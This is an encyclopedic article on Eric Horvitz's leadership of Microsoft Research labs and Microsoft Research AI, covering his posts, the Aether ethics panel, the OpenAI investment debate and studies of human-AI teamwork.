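# Eric Horvitz's Leadership of Microsoft Research Labs and Microsoft Research AI

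## The posts Horvitz held and what each one controlled

Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist, helped manage Microsoft Research from 2010 to 2020. He began as deputy head of its main lab, in Redmond, Washington, and ended as director of all its labs outside Asia. In that last job, he also launched Microsoft Research AI, an artificial intelligence unit, in July 2017. In March 2020 he handed over the labs and became Microsoft's first chief scientific officer.

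Microsoft founded Microsoft Research in 1991 to do basic and applied research in computer science and software engineering. By 2010, its staff worked on more than 55 areas of computing, with labs in Redmond, Silicon Valley, Cambridge in Massachusetts, Cambridge in England, Beijing and Bangalore, and smaller centres elsewhere (Microsoft, 2010). The division published its results openly and also supplied Microsoft's product groups, and outsiders argued for years about whether the products benefited enough from its research. Xconomy's *The Future of Microsoft Research*, an interview from late 2013 with the division's new head, Peter Lee, counted about 1,100 scientists and engineers and noted the complaint that they contributed little to the company's profits. Lee replied that research took only about 1 percent of Microsoft's budget, roughly what the company spent on artwork and lawns.

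Horvitz studied biophysics at Binghamton University, spent a summer recording from neurons in a mouse brain, and entered medical school at Stanford. There he decided that he had been studying the brain the wrong way. He told Quartz for a May 2017 profile that it was like sticking a wire into a computer chip and trying to infer the operating system. He finished his medical degree and then took a PhD in artificial intelligence, also at Stanford. One of his early systems was meant to help trauma surgeons tell respiratory distress from respiratory failure, but computers were then so slow that a good answer could arrive too late to use. His 1990 thesis addressed the general problem of how a program with limited time and computing power should choose between rough and exact methods, and when it should stop computing and act. He joined Microsoft as a researcher in 1993.

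### From deputy to director in Redmond

Horvitz's first management post with a known date was deputy managing director of Microsoft Research Redmond, which he took in 2010. GeekWire, reporting on his promotion in May 2017, and DeepAI, a site that compiles researchers' profiles, both give that year. GeekWire describes him as deputy for all of Microsoft Research, which is too broad. Knies's *Horvitz Joins American Academy of Arts and Sciences*, a company post about a ceremony in October 2011, gives the Redmond title. Engadget's *Microsoft appoints its first-ever chief scientific officer* (2020) says he spent the better part of 16 years as a principal researcher, which would run to about 2009, but names no new post for that year.

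The managing director above him was Peter Lee, who had headed the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon University and then an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Lee started on 27 September 2010, according to Knies in *New Redmond Lab Head Seeks Elegance*. He succeeded Rico Malvar, who became the division's chief scientist, and reported to Rick Rashid, the head of Microsoft Research since its founding.

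At the end of 2012 Lee moved up to oversee the American labs, and Microsoft asked the two deputies in Redmond, Horvitz and Yi-Min Wang, to run the lab as managing co-directors. Horvitz and Wang (2012) reported the change in *Microsoft Research Redmond*, the lab's review of the year. A few weeks earlier Microsoft had hired Jeannette Wing, another computer scientist from Carnegie Mellon, to head Microsoft Research International under Rashid (Microsoft, 2012). In July 2013 Rashid moved to a different role and Lee took charge of the whole division.

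It is less clear when Horvitz became sole director in Redmond. DeepAI lists him as director from 2013 but does not specify whether he shared the post. The speakers' list for Microsoft Research's *Faculty Summit 2014* (2014), held that July, gives his title as managing director in Redmond, without the "co-", so he probably became sole director in the preceding eighteen months. In November 2016, Horvitz (2016) used the title "Technical Fellow and Director" in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. Technical fellow is a senior rank for Microsoft's scientists and engineers, and he still directed the Redmond lab.

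Executives above the lab directors held the power to close a lab. In September 2014, Microsoft told its Silicon Valley researchers that their lab would close the next day, as part of new chief executive Satya Nadella's plan to cut 18,000 jobs by the end of the year. The Computing Research Association's *The Closing of MSR Silicon Valley* (2014) describes the open letter that academic computer scientists sent about the closure. They addressed it to Harry Shum, the executive vice president for technology and research, and to Lee and Wing, by then the vice presidents for research, but not to any lab director.

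### What the director of a lab decided

A director's most lasting decisions were probably about hiring, because a lab's staff changed slowly. In *Microsoft Research Redmond*, a review of 2011, Lee reported that the lab had more than 300 researchers and engineers and hired more than 20 people that year from hundreds of applicants. Horvitz and Wang reported that in 2012 the lab recruited in algorithms and computer systems. It also worked with its sister labs to found a new one in New York City.

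The director also had to decide how much of the lab's effort should go to work that would produce results soon. When Lee arrived in 2010, he wanted equal emphasis on curiosity-driven research, problems that product groups faced, and disruptive ideas that might threaten Microsoft's own business. A year later he mapped the lab's portfolio on two axes, one running from short-term to long-term results and the other from solving someone's immediate problem to seeking understanding for its own sake. Horvitz and Wang kept the scheme. In their 2012 review, they linked to Lee's map and committed the lab to "a spectrum of time horizons".

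In 2012, the far end of that spectrum was Station Q, Microsoft's quantum computing effort, which the Redmond lab had begun managing the year before. Using a setup that Station Q had proposed and funded, a team at Delft University of Technology reported evidence for the Majorana fermion, a particle that Station Q hoped to use in a quantum computer. Any product was still many years away. Other projects had already reached customers. Flash Fill, a feature of Excel 2013, came out of research on program synthesis, in which software builds a small program from examples. A user types the first entries of a column, and Excel infers the rule and fills in the rest.

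Much of the 2012 review covers the transfer of research to products. A new method of coding stored data, which lets a system rebuild lost pieces from the surviving ones, won a best-paper award and cut storage costs in Microsoft's cloud service. The Windows Phone 8 keyboard used the lab's text prediction. Hospitals used the lab's predictive models of patients' outcomes through Caradigm, a joint venture of Microsoft and GE Healthcare. Microsoft teams applied the lab's code-checking tools to Windows RT, a version of Windows for ARM chips. The lab also released the source code of Z3, an automated theorem prover, to the computing community.

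Horvitz and Wang had just taken over when they wrote this celebratory review of a year in which Lee was still director. It is good evidence of the job's range but not of Horvitz's own choices. It includes no budgets or projects that the lab stopped, which weakens its case for patience with long-term research. Like Lee before them, Horvitz and Wang pointed to Kinect, the motion-sensing device for Microsoft's Xbox game console. Lee had written that its microphone array grew out of more than a decade of blue-sky research. That may well be right, but one success is not enough to determine how many other ten-year projects a director should support.

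Horvitz believed in thinking long term. As director in Redmond, he gave each of his employees a copy of David McCullough's *The Wright Brothers* and asked them to read every word. He told Quartz he was struck that only 50 summers passed between canvas flapping on a beach and the Boeing 707.

### Directing the labs outside Asia

While Horvitz ran the Redmond lab, Microsoft changed the organisation above it. On 29 September 2016 the company announced an AI and Research Group under Shum, which joined the research division to product teams, including those for the search engine Bing and the digital assistant Cortana (Microsoft, 2016). The group had more than 5,000 people, and its main business was products. If Microsoft Research still had the 1,100 or so staff it had two years before, it made up about a fifth of the group. Shum said that his job had been to make research "even more of a value-creation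 engine" for the company. In a company blog post the same day, he gave another reason for the merger, that AI was "shifting the computer science research supply chain" (Microsoft, 2016).

Wing, by then corporate vice president of Microsoft Research, was the next to leave. On 1 May 2017, Columbia University's *President Bollinger Names Microsoft Research Head Jeannette Wing* (2017) announced that she would direct the university's Data Science Institute. A day later, *Eric Horvitz, Former CCC Council Member, is New Head of Research* (Wright, 2017) reported that Horvitz would succeed her.

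"Head of research" was an overstatement. Horvitz's title was Director of Microsoft Research Labs, and GeekWire's report sets out its limits. He took over five labs:

- Redmond
- New England, in Cambridge, Massachusetts
- New York City
- Cambridge, England
- Bangalore, India

Lee oversaw Microsoft Research Asia, centred on Beijing, and a separate arm called New Experiences and Technologies (NExT). Shum ranked above both Lee and Horvitz. Horvitz oversaw the Bangalore lab, so the usual description of his remit as the labs "outside Asia" means those outside Microsoft Research Asia, not outside the continent.

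Montreal was added later, and Microsoft's official biography of Horvitz lists it as a sixth lab. In January 2018, Microsoft named Geoffrey Gordon, an AI researcher, as the Montreal lab's research director and said it hoped to double the lab's size within two years, to as many as 75 technical experts (Microsoft, 2018). Jennifer Chayes was managing director of the Montreal, New England and New York labs. Horvitz therefore presumably oversaw three of his six labs through her and was less directly involved in choosing their people and projects than he had been in Redmond.

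Horvitz told Quartz he wanted to use the job to bring each lab's AI expertise into Microsoft's core products, set up a dedicated AI initiative in Redmond, and make Microsoft Research a place that studies the effects of AI on society. He said the work would be "game-changing".

His new post gave him more control over some of these goals than others. The AI initiative was within his own labs and opened about two months later. Research on society depended largely on whom the labs hired and what they encouraged, which a director controls. To get AI into core products, he needed the consent of people who did not work for him. The Bing and Cortana teams reported to Shum, as the labs did, but Office and Windows belonged to other engineering divisions, as GeekWire noted in a later account of the group.

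### The handover of March 2020

That account, from November 2019, was about Shum's departure, planned for 1 February 2020 after 23 years at Microsoft. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, took over Shum's responsibilities immediately while keeping his own. Scott's expanded job covered AI strategy, the research division and product groups including Bing.

In March 2020 Scott rearranged the leadership of research. Business Insider India's *Microsoft adds a chief scientific officer to its upper leadership* (2020) reported that Microsoft had created the post of chief scientific officer for Horvitz and put Lee in charge of all of Microsoft Research. Lee had held that position once before, from 2013, and this time he also ran Microsoft's healthcare business.

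Lee took over the labs that Horvitz had directed, along with control over hiring, the research portfolio and dealings with product groups. He gained more than Horvitz gave up, because he also received the teams that try to build new businesses out of research. GeekWire named Research Canvas, Healthcare NExT and Foundry99 among them. This ended the 2017 split, in which one person headed most of the labs and another headed Asia and NExT.

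From then on, Horvitz mainly had the power to advise. Microsoft described the new post as "cross-company leadership" on scientific trends and on questions involving both technology and society. A spokesperson's email, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Microsoft taps first chief scientist*, referred to "he and his org", so the post came with some staff, though not on the scale of six labs. Its subject matter was wider than before. Bekker (2020), in *Former Microsoft Research Director Becomes Its First Chief Scientific Officer*, lists biology, medical informatics, physics, sustainability, economics and the social and behavioural sciences alongside AI.

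Horvitz wrote on LinkedIn that he hoped to have a deeper influence on what Microsoft worked on and where it put its money, GeekWire reported. Business Insider India expected him to provide some of the companywide guidance on AI that would otherwise have come from Shum, and in that respect his new post reached parts of Microsoft that a director of labs did not. But Scott and Lee now had authority over research staff and projects, and Horvitz had to persuade them. He kept one formal role from his years as director, leading Aether, Microsoft's internal advisory body on AI and ethics. Engadget called him its co-chair in 2020, while Microsoft's biography lists him as founder and chair.

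## Setting up Microsoft Research AI in 2017

By 2017, artificial intelligence research had split into separate specialities. Computer vision experts rarely talked to experts in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Horvitz blamed "a tremendous amount of centrifugal force over the years", Bloomberg's *Microsoft Creates New AI Lab to Take on Google's DeepMind* (2017) reported. Each speciality had its own conferences and tests of progress, so a researcher could do well without asking how a vision system might work with a dialogue system. With Microsoft Research AI (MSR AI), Horvitz tried to bring some of these researchers back together.

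### The remedy

Harry Shum, Horvitz's superior, announced the unit in London on 12 July 2017. It started with about 100 researchers and engineers whom Microsoft already employed, including specialists in perception, learning, reasoning and language, and brought them into one organisation at the company's headquarters in Redmond. BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Chases General AI with New Research Group* (2017) counted 15 groups and 13 projects on the unit's website, or about seven people per group. Xconomy's *Microsoft Paints Picture of Helpful A.I., Deployed to Benefit Humans* found only 87 names on the staff page and put Shum's whole AI and Research Group at some 7,500 people, which made Horvitz's unit little more than 1 percent of the group. Darrow (2017), in *Microsoft Debuts AI Unit to Take on Tricky Questions*, called the unit roughly analogous to DeepMind, Google's sister company in London,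 although the two were more alike in ambition than in size.

Horvitz also planned to hire computer scientists and experts in fields such as cognitive psychology from outside Microsoft. He told Bloomberg that the unit would work with the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). People combine sight, speech and planning without effort, so research on the human mind might suggest how a machine could do the same. Microsoft described this part of the plan as an effort to "unravel the mysteries of human intellect" and use the knowledge to build more flexible AI.

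The last part of the remedy was a set of long-term goals that all the groups would share. In *Faculty Summit 2017 focuses on technical breakthroughs and societal influences*, Horvitz (2017) named two. One was to learn more about which methods could lead to more general AI, and the other was to improve methods for strengthening people's own thinking and inventiveness.

By general AI, Horvitz meant a single system that can handle many kinds of task. Bloomberg gave the example of a system that could plan a drive across a city, work out how to minimise the user's income tax, and understand sarcasm. Horvitz promised only to understand the methods better, and his launch post gave no deadline and no test of success. That is normal for basic research, but it makes the unit hard to judge afterwards.

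### Integrative AI and the Platform for Situated Intelligence

The unit used the term "integrative AI" for combining separate abilities in one working system. One of its projects, the Platform for Situated Intelligence, gave researchers an open set of tools for building such systems quickly. "Situated" means that the system operates in a physical place, among people, and must interpret both.

Sean Andrist, a researcher in the unit, described several of these systems for a September 2019 workshop, including smart elevators, virtual receptionists and robots that give directions (Microsoft Research, 2019). A directions robot needs cameras and microphones, software that finds faces and follows bodies, a speech recogniser, a dialogue system that decides what to say, and a controller for its voice and gestures. The platform treats each of these as a component and connects them with streams of data.

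Timing is a problem because the components work at different speeds. Suppose a visitor points down a corridor and asks, "Is it that way?" The body tracker finds the raised arm in a fraction of a second, but the speech recogniser may not finish until the question ends. By then the visitor has lowered the arm. A program that combined the latest output of each component would match "that way" to an arm hanging at the visitor's side. The platform therefore labels each piece of data with the time of the original event and keeps the label through later processing. The dialogue system can then look up where the arm was when the visitor spoke.

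Even with labels, the robot still has to wait for slow components, and if it waits too long, it seems not to have heard. Many times a minute, it must decide when to stop computing and act, which is the problem Horvitz addressed in his thesis.

Coordination is difficult even when the timing is right. The robot has to judge whether a visitor is talking to it or to a friend, and whose turn it is to speak. Andrist also listed how close people stand and how they arrange themselves in a conversation as research problems. If the vision software wrongly decides that someone has walked away, the dialogue system may stop in the middle of an answer, even though both components would score well on their own tests. Vision and dialogue researchers working apart would have little reason to notice this failure, which is a good argument for Horvitz's approach. But the unit gave a larger home to work that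 already existed, since Horvitz's own research group had worked on situated systems for years before 2017.

### What the unit produced by 2020

The 2019 workshop gives the best single view of the unit's work near the end of Horvitz's time as director. Microsoft had invited the audience of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers to Redmond, so the programme was partly an advertisement. It lists an opening by Horvitz followed by nine talks.

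Three of them combined methods from different parts of the field. Andrist spoke on situated systems. Jianfeng Gao's deep learning group worked on language, image captioning, and following spoken or written directions through a visual scene. Alex Polozov's group combined neural networks, which are good at finding patterns in messy data, with formal logic, which can guarantee that an answer obeys the user's rules.

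Most of the other talks were closer to a single speciality, such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or the defence of machine learning against corrupted data. One covered Microsoft's 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction. Neither cognitive psychology nor the MIT centre appears in the programme. One day of talks can't cover everything 100 people do, but the programme suggests that the unit had integrated some of its work while much of it remained as separate as before.

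Gao's group also produced the unit's main language model, MT-DNN, in early 2019. It creates embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of words and sentences so that a computer can compare them. Gao explained the aim in a March 2019 post for Microsoft Research, *Towards universal language embeddings*. The group took BERT, a model that Google had trained on a large body of text by having it guess missing words, and trained it further on several language tasks at once, so that what it learned from one task could help with the others. This was an advance in how to use BERT, though Google had done the most expensive part of the training. Two of MT-DNN's four authors worked for a Microsoft product team, Dynamics 365 AI.

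Microsoft's other language models of the time came from elsewhere in the company. Microsoft Research Asia, which Horvitz did not direct, developed several. A separate team called Project Turing built Turing-NLG, which Microsoft announced in February 2020. Turing-NLG had 17 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), about 50 times as many as the largest BERT.

### The alternative of training larger models

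Turing-NLG belonged to a different approach to general AI. Its supporters expected that a single neural network with enough data and computing power would acquire many abilities by itself, without anyone having to design the connections between those abilities. OpenAI was the company most committed to this idea, and Horvitz dealt with it early on.

In January 2018, Microsoft executives were debating whether to expand their cloud-computing deal with OpenAI. OpenAI had earlier asked for 10,000 servers to train a system that would beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2, and Microsoft had refused because of the cost. Horvitz, then still director of the labs, wrote in an email that he had tried another approach, proposing a collaboration on "extending human intellect with AI — versus beating humans" in a Skype call with OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. GeekWire found the email among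 documents released in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

This was the second of his unit's two goals. Horvitz wrote that the call was friendly but that he sensed little interest. He suspected that the Dota work was "motivated by a need to show how AI can crush humans", in line with Musk's warnings about AI. Shum was sceptical too. He had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough.

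Eighteen months later, in July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, had made the case for it on 12 June in an email to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), which a court later released in part. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of the largest BERT model, with 340 million parameters, because its computing infrastructure was inadequate. Google had finished BERT at least six months before Microsoft began, and used the time to put it into products. Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML [machine learning] scale".

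Scott also admitted that he had been dismissive while OpenAI and Google's labs competed at "game-playing" stunts. "That was a mistake," he wrote, because the labs later used the infrastructure they had built for games to train language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Horvitz had doubted the same kind of work. But he wrote his email five months before OpenAI published its first GPT model in June 2018, so it doesn't prove that he misjudged language models.

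Microsoft had supplied OpenAI with discounted computing since 2016, so Confino (2024) goes too far in crediting this exchange with starting Microsoft's investment in AI. But the email clearly mattered, and Nadella forwarded it to the chief financial officer as a good explanation of why he wanted the deal. Gates disagreed and wanted Microsoft to develop the technology itself. Nadella testified that he and Scott made the decision because OpenAI's work on large language models looked more promising than the other approaches of the time.

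They were right about the first of the unit's goals, more general AI. One kind of neural network, the transformer, turned out to work for text, images and speech, so specialists in all three came to share methods without anyone reorganising them. That did more to reunite the field than a new unit in Redmond could have. The commercial results were also enormous. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, reached 100 million users within two months.

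The case for integrative AI is stronger on the second goal. A larger model is not enough by itself to give a robot good manners in conversation, or for a designer to know when a person would rather be left alone. Someone has to study people using the system. Engineers can also test and replace the parts of an integrated system one at a time, which is hard to do inside a single network. This kind of work was also within the budget of 100 researchers in 2017, when Microsoft would not pay for OpenAI's servers. The two approaches can be combined, since a large model can replace several components of a situated system and leave the rest in place.

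None of this shows that MSR AI did poor research. In the legible parts of his email, Scott names the machine learning teams in Bing, vision and speech, and describes their core deep learning groups as very small. He does not mention Horvitz's unit there, though most of the email's four pages are blacked out. His main complaint was about infrastructure, which a research director did not control. The court documents are also a partial record, chosen to support Musk's case, and GeekWire's account of them includes no opinion from Horvitz on the 2019 investment. Still, Microsoft's leaders looked outside the company for general AI two years after it set up a unit in 2017 to work towards it.

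### Aether

On the day it launched the unit, Microsoft announced an advisory panel on AI and ethics in engineering and research (Aether). Horvitz chaired the panel, which had a representative from every division of the company and reported directly to Nadella. Horvitz said its job was to work out best practices for developing and releasing AI, and "to spot issues and potential abuses of AI before they start". It could advise Nadella and his senior executives but had no announced power to stop a product.

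In April 2018 Horvitz told an audience at Carnegie Mellon University that Microsoft had given up significant sales because of Aether's reviews, GeekWire reported. He said other contracts now limited what customers could do with the technology, for instance by ruling out face recognition. He did not name the customers or the sums. The claim is plausible and more specific than most companies' statements about ethics, but Horvitz chaired Aether and outsiders could not check what he said. Microsoft Research also lists the guidelines for human-AI interaction as a joint product of Aether, the research division and the Office team.

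Critics of internal ethics bodies argue that employees cannot judge their employer independently. Such panels usually meet in private, and executives can ignore their advice, so a company can point to its panel without changing what it sells. Aether was open to this criticism, particularly because Horvitz chaired its review of technology that his own staff helped to create. He directed both the labs and MSR AI, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Eric Horvitz*. Bloomberg reported that he stressed that Microsoft's systems should be "perceived as both fair and transparent", wording that would not reassure a sceptic.

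The usual argument for an internal panel is that outsiders see a product only after its release, when changes are expensive. A panel with members in every division can hear of a doubtful contract before anyone signs it, and a direct line to the chief executive gives it considerable influence within the company. These are good reasons to have such a panel, but they do not answer the complaint about secrecy. Microsoft could have addressed that by publishing the cases Aether reviewed and their outcomes.

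### The unit after 2020

Horvitz gave up leadership of the labs in March 2020. MSR AI did not last as a separate organisation, though it is unclear exactly when it ended. Its groups continued, mostly in the Redmond lab. Microsoft Research's *Deep Learning Group*, once part of MSR AI, now belongs to that lab, as does Horvitz's old group. In 2024, the staff list of Microsoft Research's *Adaptive Systems and Interaction Group* still included Horvitz and Andrist.

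The same list included Ece Kamar, by then director of the AI Frontiers lab. Microsoft Research founded the lab in October 2023, and it is the closest thing the division now has to a successor to MSR AI. It has some of the same people, including Ahmed Awadallah, who presented MSR AI's work on language in 2019 and co-wrote one of the lab's June 2026 papers, on AI agents that operate a computer.

The lab still studies how to get separate components to work together, but the components are now mostly language models. Microsoft Research (2024) lists among the lab's past work Phi, a family of small language models, along with AutoGen and Magentic-One, which coordinate several AI agents on one task. The lab's current aims include agents that work reliably in real conditions and alongside people, a goal that would have fitted easily into Horvitz's plans for 2017.

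AI Frontiers is one of Microsoft Research's three research missions, alongside AI for Science and Health Futures. Peter Lee, who took over the labs from Horvitz, moved in March 2026 to a new post as president of Microsoft Science, and Igor Tsyganskiy succeeded him as executive vice president of Microsoft Research, according to GeekWire. Tsyganskiy also kept his job as the company's chief information security officer. On 1 October, Stiffler (2026) reported Lee's departure from Microsoft in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*. The departure did not change the leadership of research, because Tsyganskiy had already succeeded him. Lee told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*, that he would advise the racing team on AI.

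## Research on people and AI systems working together

One of MSR AI's two goals was to augment human thinking, a subject Horvitz had worked on since the 1990s. In *AI and Our Future With Machines with Dr. Eric Horvitz* (2017), a Microsoft Research podcast released five months after the unit's launch, he said some 125 years of psychology research had shown that everyone has biases and blind spots. He imagined systems that would identify what a user tends to forget, finds hard to learn or can't do while busy with something else, and would compensate for those weaknesses.

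Researchers use the term complementarity for cases where a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. Horvitz thought the person and the system also had to coordinate. In his view, ideal systems "know when to come forward" and are otherwise almost invisible. He cited Johns Hopkins University research on a robot that shares the stitching with a surgeon, each watching what the other does. Such a robot could help even if it was worse than the surgeon overall, as long as it was good at the parts the surgeon found difficult.

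Horvitz co-wrote four studies on people and AI systems working together. Ece Kamar, Bryan Wilder, Gagan Bansal and Saleema Amershi each led one, and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research worked on both Bansal's and Amershi's.

### When a person's answer is worth its cost

Volunteers in Galaxy Zoo, an online science project, classify pictures of galaxies. Any one volunteer can be wrong, so the project collects many votes on each picture. By 2012 it had more than 34 million votes on 886,000 galaxies. Many of those votes were unnecessary because the answer was clear long before the last vote. *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing* (Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz, 2012) described a system that decides after each vote whether to ask for another. Kamar was a researcher in Redmond, where Horvitz was then deputy head of the lab, and Severin Hacker was an intern from Carnegie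 Mellon.

The system starts with 453 measurements that image software has made of each galaxy. One statistical model uses these and the votes so far to predict the right classification. Another predicts how the next volunteer will vote. The system uses both models to estimate the value of information, which is the expected payoff from asking more people minus the expected payoff from stopping now. If the difference is positive, the system asks for one more vote and repeats the calculation.

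One vote rarely changes the system's answer, and for some galaxies even ten identical votes in a row would not. A program that looked only a few votes ahead would therefore calculate no benefit from asking for more and would stop too early. It also can't examine every possible sequence of votes, because an average galaxy had 44 votes and the number of sequences grows exponentially. The most successful version sampled 2,000 possible sequences and found the best stopping point in each. This overestimates the value of asking for more votes because it picks each stopping point with hindsight, but it did better than a conservative version that used one stopping point for all the sequences.

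Kamar and colleagues tested the system by replaying the recorded votes on 1,000 galaxies. A right answer earned $1, and each vote cost between a hundredth of a cent and 10 cents. When votes were cheap, the system needed 47 percent of the votes to match the accuracy of collecting them all, and 23 percent to reach 95 percent accuracy. When votes were expensive, it did no better than a program that collected no votes, because enough votes to change an answer cost as much as the answer was worth.

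An answer counted as correct if at least 80 percent of the volunteers who classified a galaxy eventually gave it. If no answer reached that level, the correct answer was "undecidable." Experts agreed with the volunteers' verdicts more than 90 percent of the time. The study therefore shows how to get the crowd's verdict with less work from volunteers, but not how to improve on that verdict.

The 2012 system's designers trained its prediction models to be as accurate as possible and only then worked out when to ask a person. In *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020), Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar instead trained the model together with the rule for consulting a person. Wilder, from Harvard University, did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research.

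In one version of their method, the model makes a prediction *m* for each training case, and the rule gives a number *q* between 0 and 1 for how much to rely on the person. If *h* is the person's recorded answer, *y* the truth and *c* the cost of asking, training tries to minimise

loss(*y*, *q·h* + (1 − *q*)·*m*) + *c·q*

If *q* is 0.9, the model's prediction makes up only a tenth of the combined answer, so a mistake by the model has little effect and training does little to correct it. If *q* is 0.1, the same mistake counts almost in full. Training therefore concentrates the model's limited capacity on the cases it will have to handle alone. The last term, *c·q*, makes the rule less likely to send every case to the person.

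The team tested both this and a jointly trained version of the 2012 value-of-information method on galaxies and on slides of lymph nodes that might contain breast cancer. For the slides, pathologists working under realistic time pressure supplied the human answers, and a pathologist with unlimited time supplied the correct ones. With the value-of-information method, joint training on galaxies cut the total loss (errors plus a penalty for asking a human) by an average of 39 percent for the simplest models and about 9 percent for larger ones. On the slides, it cut the loss by an average of 4.5 percent for the simplest models and under 2 percent for the rest. The advantage of joint training tended to grow when the team weighted a missed cancer twice as heavily as a false alarm.

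More than 68 percent of the pathologists' mistakes fell in a group that held 10 percent of the slides. The ordinary model was wrong on 29 percent of that group and the jointly trained model on none. In exchange, the jointly trained model made more mistakes on slides that the pathologists almost always got right. This is very close to what Horvitz had described on the podcast, a system that is worse in places but does well where people tend to make mistakes. But there were only 127 slides, so the group contained about a dozen, and the overall gain was 2 percent. Nobody worked with the software, either. A pathologist who knew that the computer forwarded only certain slides might read them more carefully or might tire of them, and recorded answers can't show which.

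### What an update does to a user's trust

In these two studies the software decides when to consult a person, but in many workplaces the software gives advice and a person decides whether to take it. People learn from experience where the advice is good. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who has found a diagnosis model especially helpful with older patients. An update raises the model's accuracy from 95 to 98 percent but adds new mistakes on those patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new mistakes and keeps trusting the model.

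Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested the problem with an online game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Bansal was a graduate student at the University of Washington, and Kamar and Horvitz were among the six authors. Paid workers judged whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80 percent of the time. A worker could accept the advice, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or pay for a perfect answer and make no net gain. Always accepting the advice therefore earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, such as all blue squares.

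Halfway through the experiment, an update raised the accuracy of Marvin, the AI system, to 85 percent. Scores improved for workers whose update introduced no new errors. Other workers got an update that made Marvin fail on objects it had previously got right, and they did worse than workers who had kept the old, less accurate version.

The payoffs partly explain this. A worker who knew exactly where Marvin failed could earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 objects, the improvement was worth at most 15 cents, so wrongly accepting a single recommendation, which cost 16 cents, would cancel it. The researchers chose a heavy penalty to imitate fields such as medicine. Where mistakes do less harm, or users have months to learn the new pattern of errors, a more accurate model would probably be worth the disruption.

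To measure the problem, Bansal and colleagues defined a compatibility score as the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. In an invented example of 100 cases, the old model is right on 90 and the new one on 94, but five of the new model's six errors are on cases the old model got right. Both models are right on 85 cases, so compatibility is 85/90, or 94 percent.

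The update can still hurt a user who has learned exactly which ten cases the old model gets wrong and handles those correctly herself. With the old model, she and the software get all 100 right. If she keeps the same habits after the update, she misses five new errors, so the team's accuracy falls by five points even though the model's rises by four. She also wastes time on nine cases that the new model could have handled. The score doesn't show how many of the remaining errors are new. According to the paper, it falls to 0 if all of them are, but by the paper's own formula the score in this example would still be 93 percent.

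Real models can score much lower. The researchers trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, to predict whether convicts would reoffend, patients would die in hospital or borrowers would fail to repay. Average compatibility ranged from 40 to 76 percent. Most updates change the training data less, so their scores are probably higher.

The remedy was to penalize the new model during training for errors on cases that the old model got right. A developer can set the size of the penalty, and up to a point the new model became more compatible with little loss of accuracy. Beyond that point, further gains in compatibility came with larger losses of accuracy. The compatibility score also treats all users alike, although two people may trust the same system on different cases. A follow-up, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), adapted the method to individual users.

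### The 18 guidelines

Designers of AI products must decide many details, such as when a suggestion should appear and how a user can dismiss it. By the late 2010s, there was much advice on these decisions scattered across research papers, company documents and magazine articles. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condensed it into 18 guidelines. Amershi was the lead researcher, according to Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*.

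Her team began with 168 recommendations. Three members sorted them into 35 concepts and discarded any that were too vague ("build trust"), too specific to one kind of product or not particular to AI, which left 20 guidelines. Eleven members then spent an hour looking for examples and violations of these in 13 products and features, including email filters and a navigation system. They merged guidelines that overlapped and dropped some that they rarely saw in use, which brought the list to 18. Next, 49 design practitioners tried the guidelines on 20 popular AI products. The team reworded the unclear ones and had experts evaluate the changes.

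Several of the guidelines restate the research as plain instructions. "Time services based on context" is Horvitz's point about knowing when to offer help. "Update and adapt cautiously" and "Notify users about changes" address the problem Bansal studied. Horvitz was the last of 13 authors, but eight of the 18 guidelines correspond to principles he had published twenty years earlier in a paper on systems that share control of a task with a person.

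The tests showed that designers could understand the guidelines and recognise them in real products, but not that people make better decisions with products that follow them. Dropping guidelines that few products used also favoured existing practice, since it would have excluded a good idea that no company had tried. Microsoft still offers the list in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, with a library of examples and a workbook for product teams. According to Microsoft Research, the AI Frontiers lab has a group that studies people's experience of AI.

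### Whether teams outperform their better member

Horvitz's aim depends on a person and an AI system doing better together than either does alone, which is hard to achieve in practice. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of many experiments. According to the summary in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), they found that human-AI teams frequently fail to outperform the better partner working alone.

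It matters whether a human-AI team is compared with the person alone or with the AI alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that teams often do better than the person alone. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI system may care mostly about that comparison. But if the AI alone would do better than the team, the doctor's involvement is making the diagnoses worse.

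One explanation is that people count the same evidence twice. Suppose a doctor sees an abnormal blood test and suspects a disease. An AI system that has read the same test suggests the same disease, and the doctor takes this as an independent second opinion and becomes too confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake mathematically. In the model, the benefit of AI advice is the value of what it adds to the person's knowledge, minus the harm from using it badly. If the person and the AI share little information, even a weak AI helps. If they share a moderate amount, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and only a stronger one helps. If they share most of it, the person should either decide without the AI or leave the decision to it.

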